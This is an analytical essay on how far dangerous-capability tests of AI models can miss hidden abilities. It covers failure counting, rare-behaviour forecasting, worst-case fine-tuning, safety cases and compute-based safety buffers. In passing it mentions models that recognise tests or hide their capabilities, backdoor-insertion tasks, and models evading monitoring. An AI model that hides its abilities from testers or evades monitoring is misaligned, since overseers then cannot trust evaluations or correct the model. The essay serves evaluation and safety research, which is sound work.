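Most capability tests run one agent at a time. In September 2026, OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents proved the equations can produce infinite speeds about 88 hours after the first ones started.

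OpenAI divided its agents into groups whose members could exchange messages, and gave different groups different versions of the problem. It also tried some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle the Euler problem, a related question about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. Later it used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem.

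That total is 1,300 times the 100 million tokens AISI allowed for each attempt at its simulated networks, but it comes to only about 13 million tokens per agent, an ordinary budget for a single test run. A tester could have given one agent its full share of the work and seen nothing remarkable.

The number of agents alone could explain some of this. If 10,000 agents worked separately and each had a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a proof, at least one would succeed 63% of the time. A tester who ran ten of them would see no successes 99.9% of the time. OpenAI's agents also built on one another's results, so they may have reached a proof that no single agent could have found in any number of attempts. OpenAI published no comparison with the same model working alone, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the cooperation added.

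The model was also new. OpenAI describes it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and switched the agents to a further-trained version during the project. Its staff chose where to concentrate the effort, after rumours that someone had solved two problems of this kind. The case therefore doesn't show what 10,000 copies of an older model could do. It does suggest that a test with fewer agents can be useful, since the 100-agent result on the Euler problem persuaded OpenAI that the harder one was within reach.

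Few attackers could pay for such a project today. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents wrote across all the problems they attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million at that price, but only $500,000 if the price fell 13-fold within a year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents is also growing, by 4.6-fold in a year compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity in general.

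Extra agents, like extra attempts, probably help most on tasks where a model can check its own work, but the agents must also be able to divide the task among themselves.

### Why a margin needs an expiry date

The unseen gap G therefore has a fixed part and a growing part. Let E be the elicitation gap on the day of the test, and let L(t) be what new methods, lower prices and larger groups of agents have added by time t. Protection falls short when

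E + L(t) > M.

A model can do more after it has been tested because people discover new methods for using it. The gain from these methods is zero on the day of the test and tends to grow afterward, since people keep the old methods when they discover new ones. If the gain keeps growing, a fixed safety margin will eventually be too small.

Compute-equivalent gains give a rough idea of how long a margin might last. Gains on this scale multiply, so a margin of m lasts for log(m/e) / log(g) years, where e is the gain that testers missed during testing and g is the gain that new methods add each year. For example, Anthropic adopted a sixfold buffer in 2023. If testers missed a twofold gain, a margin of that size would shrink to threefold, which would last a year if new methods add a threefold gain annually and less than six months if they add a tenfold gain.

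These growth rates are only illustrations, because nobody has a reliable figure for g. Davidson and colleagues called for researchers to track it, partly to help developers design safety buffers. Eli and Joel, who published under their first names, made an early attempt at a forecast but warned that it contains a lot of guesswork. Progress can also come in jumps. If Epoch AI's estimate is about right, reasoning training alone would have used up a sixfold margin. A sensible expiry rule would therefore set a date for the next test and bring it forward whenever a major new method appears.

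Retesting a model with current methods moves some of the accumulated gains from G into the capability floor F, where the developer can see them and respond. Until then, a company that runs the model on its own servers can watch for dangerous uses and block them, which Davidson and colleagues think might reduce the need for a buffer. An old model may also add less risk once attackers have better models to choose from. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so its original margin has to cover everything people will learn to do with it for as long as it remains worth using.

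## Methods for estimating the most a model could do

To choose a margin, a developer needs some idea of how large the unseen gap G could be. Researchers have found ways to put an upper limit on parts of it.

### Counting failures

The simplest method uses only the number of failed attempts. A model that succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The largest p that remains plausible after n failures is the one that makes this probability 5%:

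(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper bound at 95% confidence, meaning that if the success rate were higher than 3/n, n failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The table shows the bound for different numbers of failures, along with the chance that a tester would miss an ability that works once in a thousand attempts.

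| Failures without a success | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of missing a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 520 | 0.6% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | practically zero |

If a model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is still about 3%. Even a model with a true success rate of 0.1% has a 37% chance of failing 1,000 attempts in a row. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts, all of them failures. At the $10 per attempt that AISI paid in its long cyber tests, that would cost $30,000 for a single task.

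*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applied this arithmetic to eight widely used test sets, most of which measure how often a model gives harmful answers. The largest had 2,100 prompts. Kaur concluded that such tests are adequate for harms that occur about once in a hundred prompts. For harms that occur once in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 prompts.

The rule of three assumes independent attempts, but test sets often contain many rewordings of the same question. In one of Kaur's examples, prompts come in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family. A set of 520 such prompts carries roughly as much information as 150 independent ones, which raises the bound from 0.6% to about 2%. If an expert sends a model a hundred messages, adapting each one to the last reply, they count as one attempt.

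The bound also applies only to the tasks, prompts, tools and budget that the testers used. A better scaffold changes p, which makes the earlier failures weak evidence. Kaur therefore recommends a positive control, in which testers run the same procedure on a model they know has the ability and record how often they find it. The results would give an estimate of q, the probability that testers miss an ability the model has.

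If a procedure finds a dangerous ability in nine out of ten models that have it, and raises a false alarm for one in ten safe models, a clean result cuts the odds that a model is dangerous to a ninth of what they were. Two independent clean results cut them to an eighty-first. But if the procedure raises a false alarm for 85% of safe models, a clean result cuts the odds only to two-thirds. According to Kaur, AI companies routinely build models that could serve as controls but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Even a good control could mislead if the model under test recognises the test.

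### Forecasting rare behaviour

A low success rate can still matter when a model has many users. At a rate of 0.1%, a million attempts produce about a thousand successes. Developers can't run a million attempts for every danger, so some researchers try to extrapolate from smaller samples.

Counting treats all failures alike, although some came closer to success than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this difference in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply, so researchers can calculate how likely a particular harmful reply is without seeing the model give it. Jones and colleagues calculated this probability for each query in a small sample, took the ten highest values and extended the trend to larger numbers of queries.

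"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" found that if p is the probability that the most dangerous query in n produces a harmful reply, −ln(−ln p) rises roughly in a straight line with ln n. For example, suppose the most dangerous query in a hundred produces the harmful reply with probability 10⁻⁴, and the most dangerous in a thousand with probability 10⁻². The exponent has halved as the number of queries grew tenfold. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase, the most dangerous query in 10,000 will produce the harmful reply about 10% of the time, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 32% of the time. A tester who had tried a thousand queries once each would probably have seen no harmful reply.

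To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. The average error was about fiftyfold, so some of the misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated it in 72%.

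Most of these tests looked for one exact harmful sentence. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled many replies to each query and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query would work more than half the time.

The method assumes that future queries will resemble those in the sample. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the model's replies. Their largest forecasts covered hundreds of thousands of queries, whereas popular services handle billions a day. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that forecasts tend to be too low when real use includes a rare kind of input missing from the test set. It proposes training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast.

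Other researchers make rare replies more common, then adjust their estimates to account for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by altering a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, then weighting each harmful reply by how much less likely the original model is to produce it. If the unsafe version gives a harmful reply one time in ten, and the original is a thousand times less likely to give the same reply, the estimated rate for the original is one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need tens of thousands of replies to measure that. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's simulations of everyday use have the same weakness and become imprecise once a behaviour is rare enough.

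These methods cover the part of G that comes from large numbers of attempts, but not the part that comes from new scaffolds or further training, which change the probabilities themselves.

### Testing with more than an attacker has

Testers can also try to outdo any plausible attacker, so that their own failure suggests an attacker would fail too. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. Its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

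OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialised data and can spend a million dollars or more on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded one of the company's models for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and gave it specialised problems, including laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden piece of text.

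The researchers compared the result with o3, which OpenAI had already judged below its "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They also compared it with three open-weight models from other companies to see how much the release would add to what anyone could already download.

The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On four tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Every version of gpt-oss matched o3 or scored below it, and no model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Other methods, such as letting the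 model choose among several next steps, added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. A well-resourced attacker might make that many attempts in private, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either field. OpenAI released the model.

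This ceiling depends on o3, and OpenAI's judgment of o3 was also based on tests. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods before the release, pointed out that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. The fourth, ProtocolQA, tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols, and METR thought it especially important to whether a model would count as "High". When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI said that it makes a holistic judgment, and later that it had internal thresholds, which it did not share. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close the fine-tuned model came to the "High" threshold, or how much margin OpenAI left.

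OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether releasing the model was a good idea. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR's table lists eight as adopted.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have found the model's full ability. Their training dataset was fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and their scaffolds were simple. They also did not restore the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, though an attacker could try to. However, they did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much capability gpt-oss added beyond theirs. They warn against relying on that comparison alone, because a series of releases could each add only a little capability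 and still end at a dangerous level.

The study is good evidence about what a skilled attacker could have done with gpt-oss in August 2025, but weaker evidence about later attackers, who have had stronger models to help them write scaffolds and training data.

### Learning from comparable models

OpenAI's study shows how far one team could push one model. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked at how far thousands of developers had pushed models with similar amounts of training computation. They collected results for about 5,000 models on six benchmarks and tested more than 2,000 others themselves. For each amount of computation, they estimated the score that 98% of the models fall below, rather than the highest score, which a few unreliable results could distort.

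For models whose main training took 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, this boundary was 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems and 42% on a set of graduate-level science questions. A developer could check its own testing against such figures. If its model scores 30% on the mathematics problems, where the best comparable models reach 54%, better post-training might add 24 points.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the boundary with the scores of models that had received only their main training. These models were already close to the boundary on tests that depend mostly on knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and following instructions. This suggests that fine-tuning by an attacker would improve a model's reasoning more than its knowledge, which fits OpenAI's finding that extra biology training helped less than web access and removing refusals.

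Zhang and colleagues drew the boundary from one group of models and checked it against models from the next few months. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of models below it stayed within 2 percentage points of the expected 98%. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the old boundary. They caution that the true limit may be higher if a good training method is rare in their data, and that a new kind of method could raise it.

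This approach has two further difficulties when used for dangerous capabilities. Thousands of developers publish scores in mathematics, but hardly any publish scores for complete cyberattacks. Also, few other models are trained with as much computation as the most capable ones, so a developer of a frontier model would have to extrapolate, which Zhang and colleagues avoided in their main checks.

### Arguing that a model is unable to cause harm

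A developer can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how an inability argument would work. A red team, which thinks like an attacker, lists ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe if it had no restrictions. The team then designs safe proxy tasks that the model would have to be able to complete before it could carry out any of those plans. Testers fine-tune the model on human demonstrations of the tasks and show that it still fails.

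The developer also has to show that fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant ability, that the model will not gain the ability while it is in use, and that the red team is about as good as real attackers at finding dangerous strategies. Clymer and colleagues divide the argument into five claims, all of which must hold. If each claim were 95% certain and independent of the others, the probability that all five hold would be only 77%.

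The claim about the red team is hard to defend because a red team will probably not find the best possible scaffold. The developer could watch for better scaffolds and withdraw the model if one made it dangerous, but this works only if nobody else has a copy. Otherwise, the developer needs a margin large enough that the gains from new scaffolds are unlikely to exceed it.

Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the margin by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task. The margin is the difference in difficulty between the hardest version the model can do and the real task. For example, a model that can exploit a flaw only when testers point it out is further from a real attack than one that can find the flaw itself. But a gap in difficulty can't be converted directly into months of progress or the power of a future scaffold, so someone still has to judge how large a gap is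 enough.

Clymer and colleagues thought that inability arguments could be strong for 2024 models but would not work for much more capable ones. A system that could automate half of cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. In cybersecurity, developers of the strongest models can hardly use the argument any more, because two of those models have broken into AISI's hardened network.

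*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a more detailed inability argument for cyberattacks. The argument starts from the least demanding harmful scenarios, such as a person without security skills using a model to find and exploit software flaws in critical infrastructure. If the model can't help with these, it probably can't help with more difficult attacks either. Testers use two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. The model passes only if a novice using it performs worse than a cybersecurity apprentice would without it.

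The template lists reasons the argument might fail, which Goemans and colleagues call defeaters. One is that attackers have an incentive to keep their best scaffolds secret. Another is that a government might fine-tune the model on a private collection of software flaws that no evaluator has seen. For both problems, Goemans and colleagues suggest "sufficiently conservative capability thresholds", meaning that the developer sets the pass mark low enough to allow for some hidden improvement. They give no rule for how low that should be, and it depends on the size of the hidden improvement, which the evaluators were unable to measure.

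Nobody can design proxy tasks for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so under the template the developer instead has to watch for new kinds of attack after release and be ready to take the model offline, which is impossible with an open-weight model.

### Estimating how much the tests themselves miss

All of these methods study a particular AI model. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) instead presents a mathematical model of testing in general, to show how far test results would lag behind actual capabilities.

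They make three main assumptions. All dangerous capabilities lie on a single scale, with higher numbers for more severe dangers. Tests at each level x have a sensitivity r(x), the rate at which they detect that a model has reached that level. And evaluators report the highest level that any test detects, with no false alarms. If the model's true level is y, the probability that the tests find nothing above some lower level x is

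exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y.

This extends the reasoning behind the rule of three. The testers have another chance to detect the danger at each small stretch of the scale, and the probability that they miss it every time is the product of the probabilities of missing it each time.

If the sensitivity is a constant k, the probability that the true level exceeds the reported level by more than m is e^(−km). The average gap between the two levels is about 1/k, and the gap is smaller than 3/k with 95% probability. A developer that knew k could use this distribution to choose a margin.

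Bova and colleagues give examples on a scale from 0 to 10 with a danger threshold at 5. Their results correspond to a sensitivity of 2 for a good set of tests and 0.5 for a poor one, so the average gap is about half a point with the good tests and 2 points with the poor ones. True capability rises by one point per period. When the tests detected that a model had crossed the threshold, the good tests did so 0.5 periods late on average and the poor ones 1.5 periods late. The poor tests missed the crossing entirely in almost a tenth of cases.

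The researchers then supposed that evaluators had few tests for severe dangers, so that sensitivity fell to 0.1 above level 6. The poor tests now missed the crossing about 40% of the time, and the good ones about 10%. When the threshold was well above level 6, both sets missed the crossing more than 80% of the time. Evaluators therefore need good tests above the threshold as well as below it, because tests below it give early warning but only tests at or above it can show that a model has crossed it.

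These sensitivities are invented for illustration. Bova and colleagues considered how their model would apply to real evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another evaluation group, and concluded that the published results were not enough to work out r. They also doubt that their assumptions hold in practice. A model might be dangerous in one field and harmless in another, which a single scale can't represent. Sensitivity may also fall as models improve, because a more capable model may be better at hiding what it can do. Researchers could in principle estimate r using positive controls at several levels of ability, but they would first have to build those controls.

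### Ceilings with conditions attached

None of these methods overcomes Barnett and Thiergart's objection that tests cannot establish an upper bound. Each gives a ceiling that holds only under stated conditions: that future attempts resemble past ones, that attackers have fewer resources than testers, or that the tests have a known sensitivity.

Combining several methods helps less than it might seem to, because they depend on some of the same conditions. Most rely on the elicitation techniques known at the time. A new technique as powerful as reasoning training could invalidate a count of failures, a worst-case fine-tuning study and a boundary drawn from comparable models all at once. A developer that treated these three ceilings as independent would be too confident.

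A conditional ceiling is still useful if the developer can tell when its conditions stop holding. If someone steals the model or a much better scaffold appears, the developer has to estimate the ceiling again, or widen the margin until it can do so.

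## Margins measured in computing power and time

Anthropic made the clearest attempt to put a number on a safety buffer. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when its models need stronger safeguards, Anthropic (2023) committed to testing for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better methods, so a model trained with twice the computation of the last one and methods twice as efficient has four times the effective compute and is due for a test. Anthropic aimed to design the tests so that a model would trigger them while its effective compute was still a factor of six below the level of concern.

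Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels, and placed its own models at level 2. A level-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic promised to have level-3 security in place before it trained such a model, so it had to recognize in advance when a model was likely to reach that level. This was difficult because models grow in large steps and thorough testing takes time, partly because it usually involves fine-tuning. The buffer was meant to keep a model in training from passing the level-3 threshold between two tests.

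### How much room a sixfold buffer leaves

If a model just triggers the test at an effective compute of 1, the level of concern is 6. A model at 0.99 does not trigger the test, so Anthropic could scale it up almost fourfold, to nearly 4, before testing again. The remaining headroom would then be about 6/4, or 1.5.

Anthropic made the buffer larger than the test interval so that training could continue safely while the tests ran. The factor of 1.5 therefore had to cover any ability the model gained during testing as well as any the testers had missed.

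If the buffer is sixfold and the testers missed a gain equivalent to multiplying effective compute by g, the model reaches the level of concern once its effective compute has grown by a factor of 6/g. If the testers repeat their tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, the buffer has to be at least 4g.

| Gain the testers missed | Growth that brings the model to the level of concern | Buffer needed with fourfold test intervals |
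|---|---|---|
| None | 6-fold | 4-fold |
| 1.5-fold | 4-fold | 6-fold |
| 3-fold | 2-fold | 12-fold |
| 5-fold | 1.2-fold | 20-fold |
| 10-fold | none, since the model is already past it | 40-fold |

Known enhancements can produce compute-equivalent gains well above 1.5. Most of those that Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5, and Epoch AI's central estimate for reasoning training was about 10. But the buffer does not have to cover all of that, because test results should already reflect the gains that testers know how to produce. Anthropic's definition of a level-3 model included any capabilities that the best known techniques could bring out for less than 1% of the training cost, so the buffer only had to cover what testers missed and any new techniques invented before the next test.

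In a footnote to version 2.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) informally estimates that post-training enhancements add a threefold gain each year. At that rate, the gain is about 1.3 after three months and 1.7 after six, so a headroom of 1.5 lasts almost four and a half months. Version 1.0 also required a test every three months, however little the model had grown. That was just often enough if the estimate was right and progress was steady, but a jump as large as the one from reasoning training would still have exceeded the buffer.

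Anthropic had anticipated some of this in 2023. It wrote that higher safety levels might need either a test after every doubling of effective compute, which would leave headroom of a factor of 3, or a larger buffer to allow for progress in post-training.

Turning a factor of six into a pass mark was harder. Anthropic listed five sample tasks for its test of autonomous replication, such as fine-tuning an open-weight model to hide a backdoor in it. Each would take an expert roughly two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and triggered the test if it passed at least half the tasks. A model with a 10% success rate on every task would pass three or more of the five about 77% of the time.

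Anthropic chose the 50% mark to create the buffer, but it offered no calculation connecting half the tasks to a sixfold difference in effective compute. It could have checked this directly only after a model had proved dangerous, by testing whether a model with a sixth of the effective compute reached the 50% mark.

### Why Anthropic dropped the number

Version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024 and has since been replaced by a third version, contains neither the sixfold buffer nor the 1% rule. Anthropic explained that specific methods may become outdated as research advances, and that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer" the company should require.

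The 1% rule shows the problem with fixed figures, because a share of the training cost is a poor guide to what an attacker could afford. For GPT-4, 1% was about $500,000, less than OpenAI later assumed a capable attacker could spend. For a model that cost a billion dollars, 1% is far more than most attackers have. One percent may also have been too little to cover reasoning training, the most important enhancement of the period. Epoch AI could say only that it probably took less than 20% more computation.

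Under version 2.0, Anthropic instead had to argue that each model was "sufficiently far" below every capability threshold. Testers had to match the efforts of realistic attackers and informally estimate how much better the model might do by the next round of tests. They also had to leave a margin in case a customer fine-tuned the model, or a thief stole and improved it, in the months after testing. Anthropic acknowledged these effects were very hard to estimate. It counted only techniques available to a moderately resourced group, and it excluded "surprising advances". That is a large exclusion, because OpenAI had released the first version of o1 only a month before the policy took effect, and few people outside the company had foreseen how much reasoning training would add.

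Anthropic kept the fourfold interval as one of the signs that a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. If a model was found to be just below a threshold, the company could choose to allow less than a fourfold increase before the next test.

Anthropic had good reason to drop the sixfold figure, since nobody had measured the distance it described. But the change made the policy harder for outsiders to check, because they can't calculate the headroom from "sufficiently far". With version 1.0, anyone could work out that the headroom was only a factor of 1.5 and argue that this was too little. Anthropic could have kept a provisional figure and published its reasons for doubting it.

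### Buffers measured in months

Both versions also set a time limit between tests, because people keep finding better ways to use a model even when it doesn't get bigger. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate their effect. The limit was three months in 2023. Anthropic raised it to six months in 2024 after finding that testing every three months forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and left too little time to improve their methods.

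The longer interval gives new methods more time to improve a model. Anthropic estimated that these methods bring a threefold gain a year, and at that rate six months of gains would have exceeded the old buffer's 1.5-fold headroom. Better tests could make up for this if they missed less to begin with, but Anthropic published no figures showing whether they did.

Google DeepMind also moved away from fixed numbers. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The 2025 versions instead use an "alert threshold" for each early-warning test. A model that reaches this threshold might reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. Google DeepMind can lower the threshold or test more often if progress speeds up. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached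 the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks in 2025, Google said that a revised model might reach the dangerous level within a few months, and it sped up its work on safeguards.

An alert threshold of this kind is a buffer measured in months, since its size depends on how far Google DeepMind expects its models to advance before the next test. Months are a useful unit for a warning because a company that needs six months to improve its security has to know whether it has that long, and it can't work that out from a factor of six in effective compute. But the company must then forecast how fast its models will improve, and an outsider can't judge the buffer without knowing the forecast.

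METR's time horizon gives one way to convert months into capability. In November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of about 2^(t/3.6) over t months. The table compares growth at this rate with growth at half the rate.

| Length of the buffer | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
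| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 3.2-fold |

These figures describe a trend across new models. A company can use them to estimate how soon its next model might cross a threshold, but not how much a model it has already tested will improve with better scaffolds and tools. They also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's factor of six, because a model that handles tasks ten times as long does not necessarily have ten times the effective compute.

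Anthropic's footnote breaks growth in effective compute into 4.2-fold a year from training computation, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and threefold from post-training enhancements, which multiply to about 35-fold. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes less than five months and a sixfold increase about six, so the 2023 buffer was equivalent to roughly half a year of frontier progress.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks. The best score on the index rose almost twice as fast in the most recent two years studied as in the two years before, with the change coming in April 2024. When progress speeds up, a buffer that covers a fixed amount of capability lasts for less time, so a company that wants six months' warning has to set its trigger at a lower capability level.

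A single model can also be ahead of the trend. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about Claude Mythos Preview, argues that Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress in two months. Anthropic's own version of the index roughly supports this, putting Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, which is about five months ahead. The later Claude Opus 4.7 landed within about a point of the old trend, so the jump may not have been the start of a faster trend. Even so, one such jump can use up most of a buffer, and a company that expected six months' warning could have had only one month.

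### When a warning sign fails

A buffer of any size assumes that a model will show a milder ability before a dangerous one, and that someone will test the model after the first appears but before the second does. Barnett and Thiergart describe how each assumption can fail. They note that Anthropic's first policy and Google DeepMind's framework discuss the buffer explicitly, while OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's later policy depend on one without saying so.

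In one kind of failure, the milder ability does appear first, but the dangerous one follows before the next scheduled test. Suppose the company tests after every k-fold increase in effective compute, and the dangerous ability appears after a further d-fold increase beyond the warning sign. If d is at least k, a test always falls between the two. If d is smaller, and the warning sign is equally likely to appear at any point between tests on a logarithmic scale, the chance of catching it in time is

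ln d / ln k.

With fourfold intervals and a true gap of 6, the company always gets its warning. It gets the warning half the time if the gap is 2, and 29% of the time if the gap is 1.5. Testing after every doubling would raise those two figures to 100% and 58%. More frequent tests can therefore fix much of this problem, but they would be less thorough, which Anthropic had already found hard to accept.

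The other kind of failure is worse because the milder ability never appears first, so more frequent tests don't help. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that both abilities might depend on a third factor and arrive together when a model acquires it. Better elicitation could have the same effect. The Naptime scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows from 0.05 to 1.00, which would have passed an alarm set at 0.3 and a level of concern set at 0.6 at the same time.

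How likely a dangerous ability is to appear before its warning sign depends on how the warning task relates to the danger. In version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic considered a model safely below its threshold for automating AI research if the model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. That is a fairly sound warning sign because even an entry-level researcher has to do such tasks, so a model that can't do them can hardly do the whole job. The two abilities might still arrive close together, but the dangerous one is unlikely to come first. The inference is weaker when the warning task merely resembles the danger. A model might fail an exam about laboratory work and still help with an attack in a way the examiners had not considered.

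### Choosing what to measure

Comparing models by effective compute requires a criterion for when two models count as equal. Anthropic suggested tracking cross-entropy loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns, at each point in the text, to the token that actually comes next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower values are better for both. A loss of 0.99 means the model gives the correct token a probability of about 37% on (geometric) average, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

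To convert loss into effective compute, researchers train several models by the same methods with increasing amounts of computation, then plot loss against computation. If a model trained by new methods reaches a loss that the old methods would have needed four times the computation to reach, it has four times the effective compute. For version 2.0, Anthropic planned to measure this on text related to the dangers, such as code and science, but called the choice of method an open research question.

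In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed using the same quantity to limit how capable models may become. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data, and that prediction is therefore the best thing to track. Under the proposal, companies would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

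OpenAI also published losses for its own models, measured on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

The time between those levels depends on which trend one uses. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one. A company that set a buffer of 0.06 in 2025 and expected it to last for years would have been badly wrong. The acceleration is somewhat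 uncertain, because OpenAI's test set is small and the company has changed how it divides text into tokens.

Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want limits that can loosen as safety methods improve, and want companies to prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or say what should happen to a company that broke the rules.

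Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after its main training. But loss does not measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, which developers use to train models to reason and write working code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists OpenAI's losses alongside the same models' scores on Anthropic's capability index.

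| Model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with almost equal losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would respond to a limit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan argued that a company could change its training so that the measured loss looked worse without making the model weaker. Companies would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks in which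 models earn rewards, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Alongside loss, Kaplan would therefore track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

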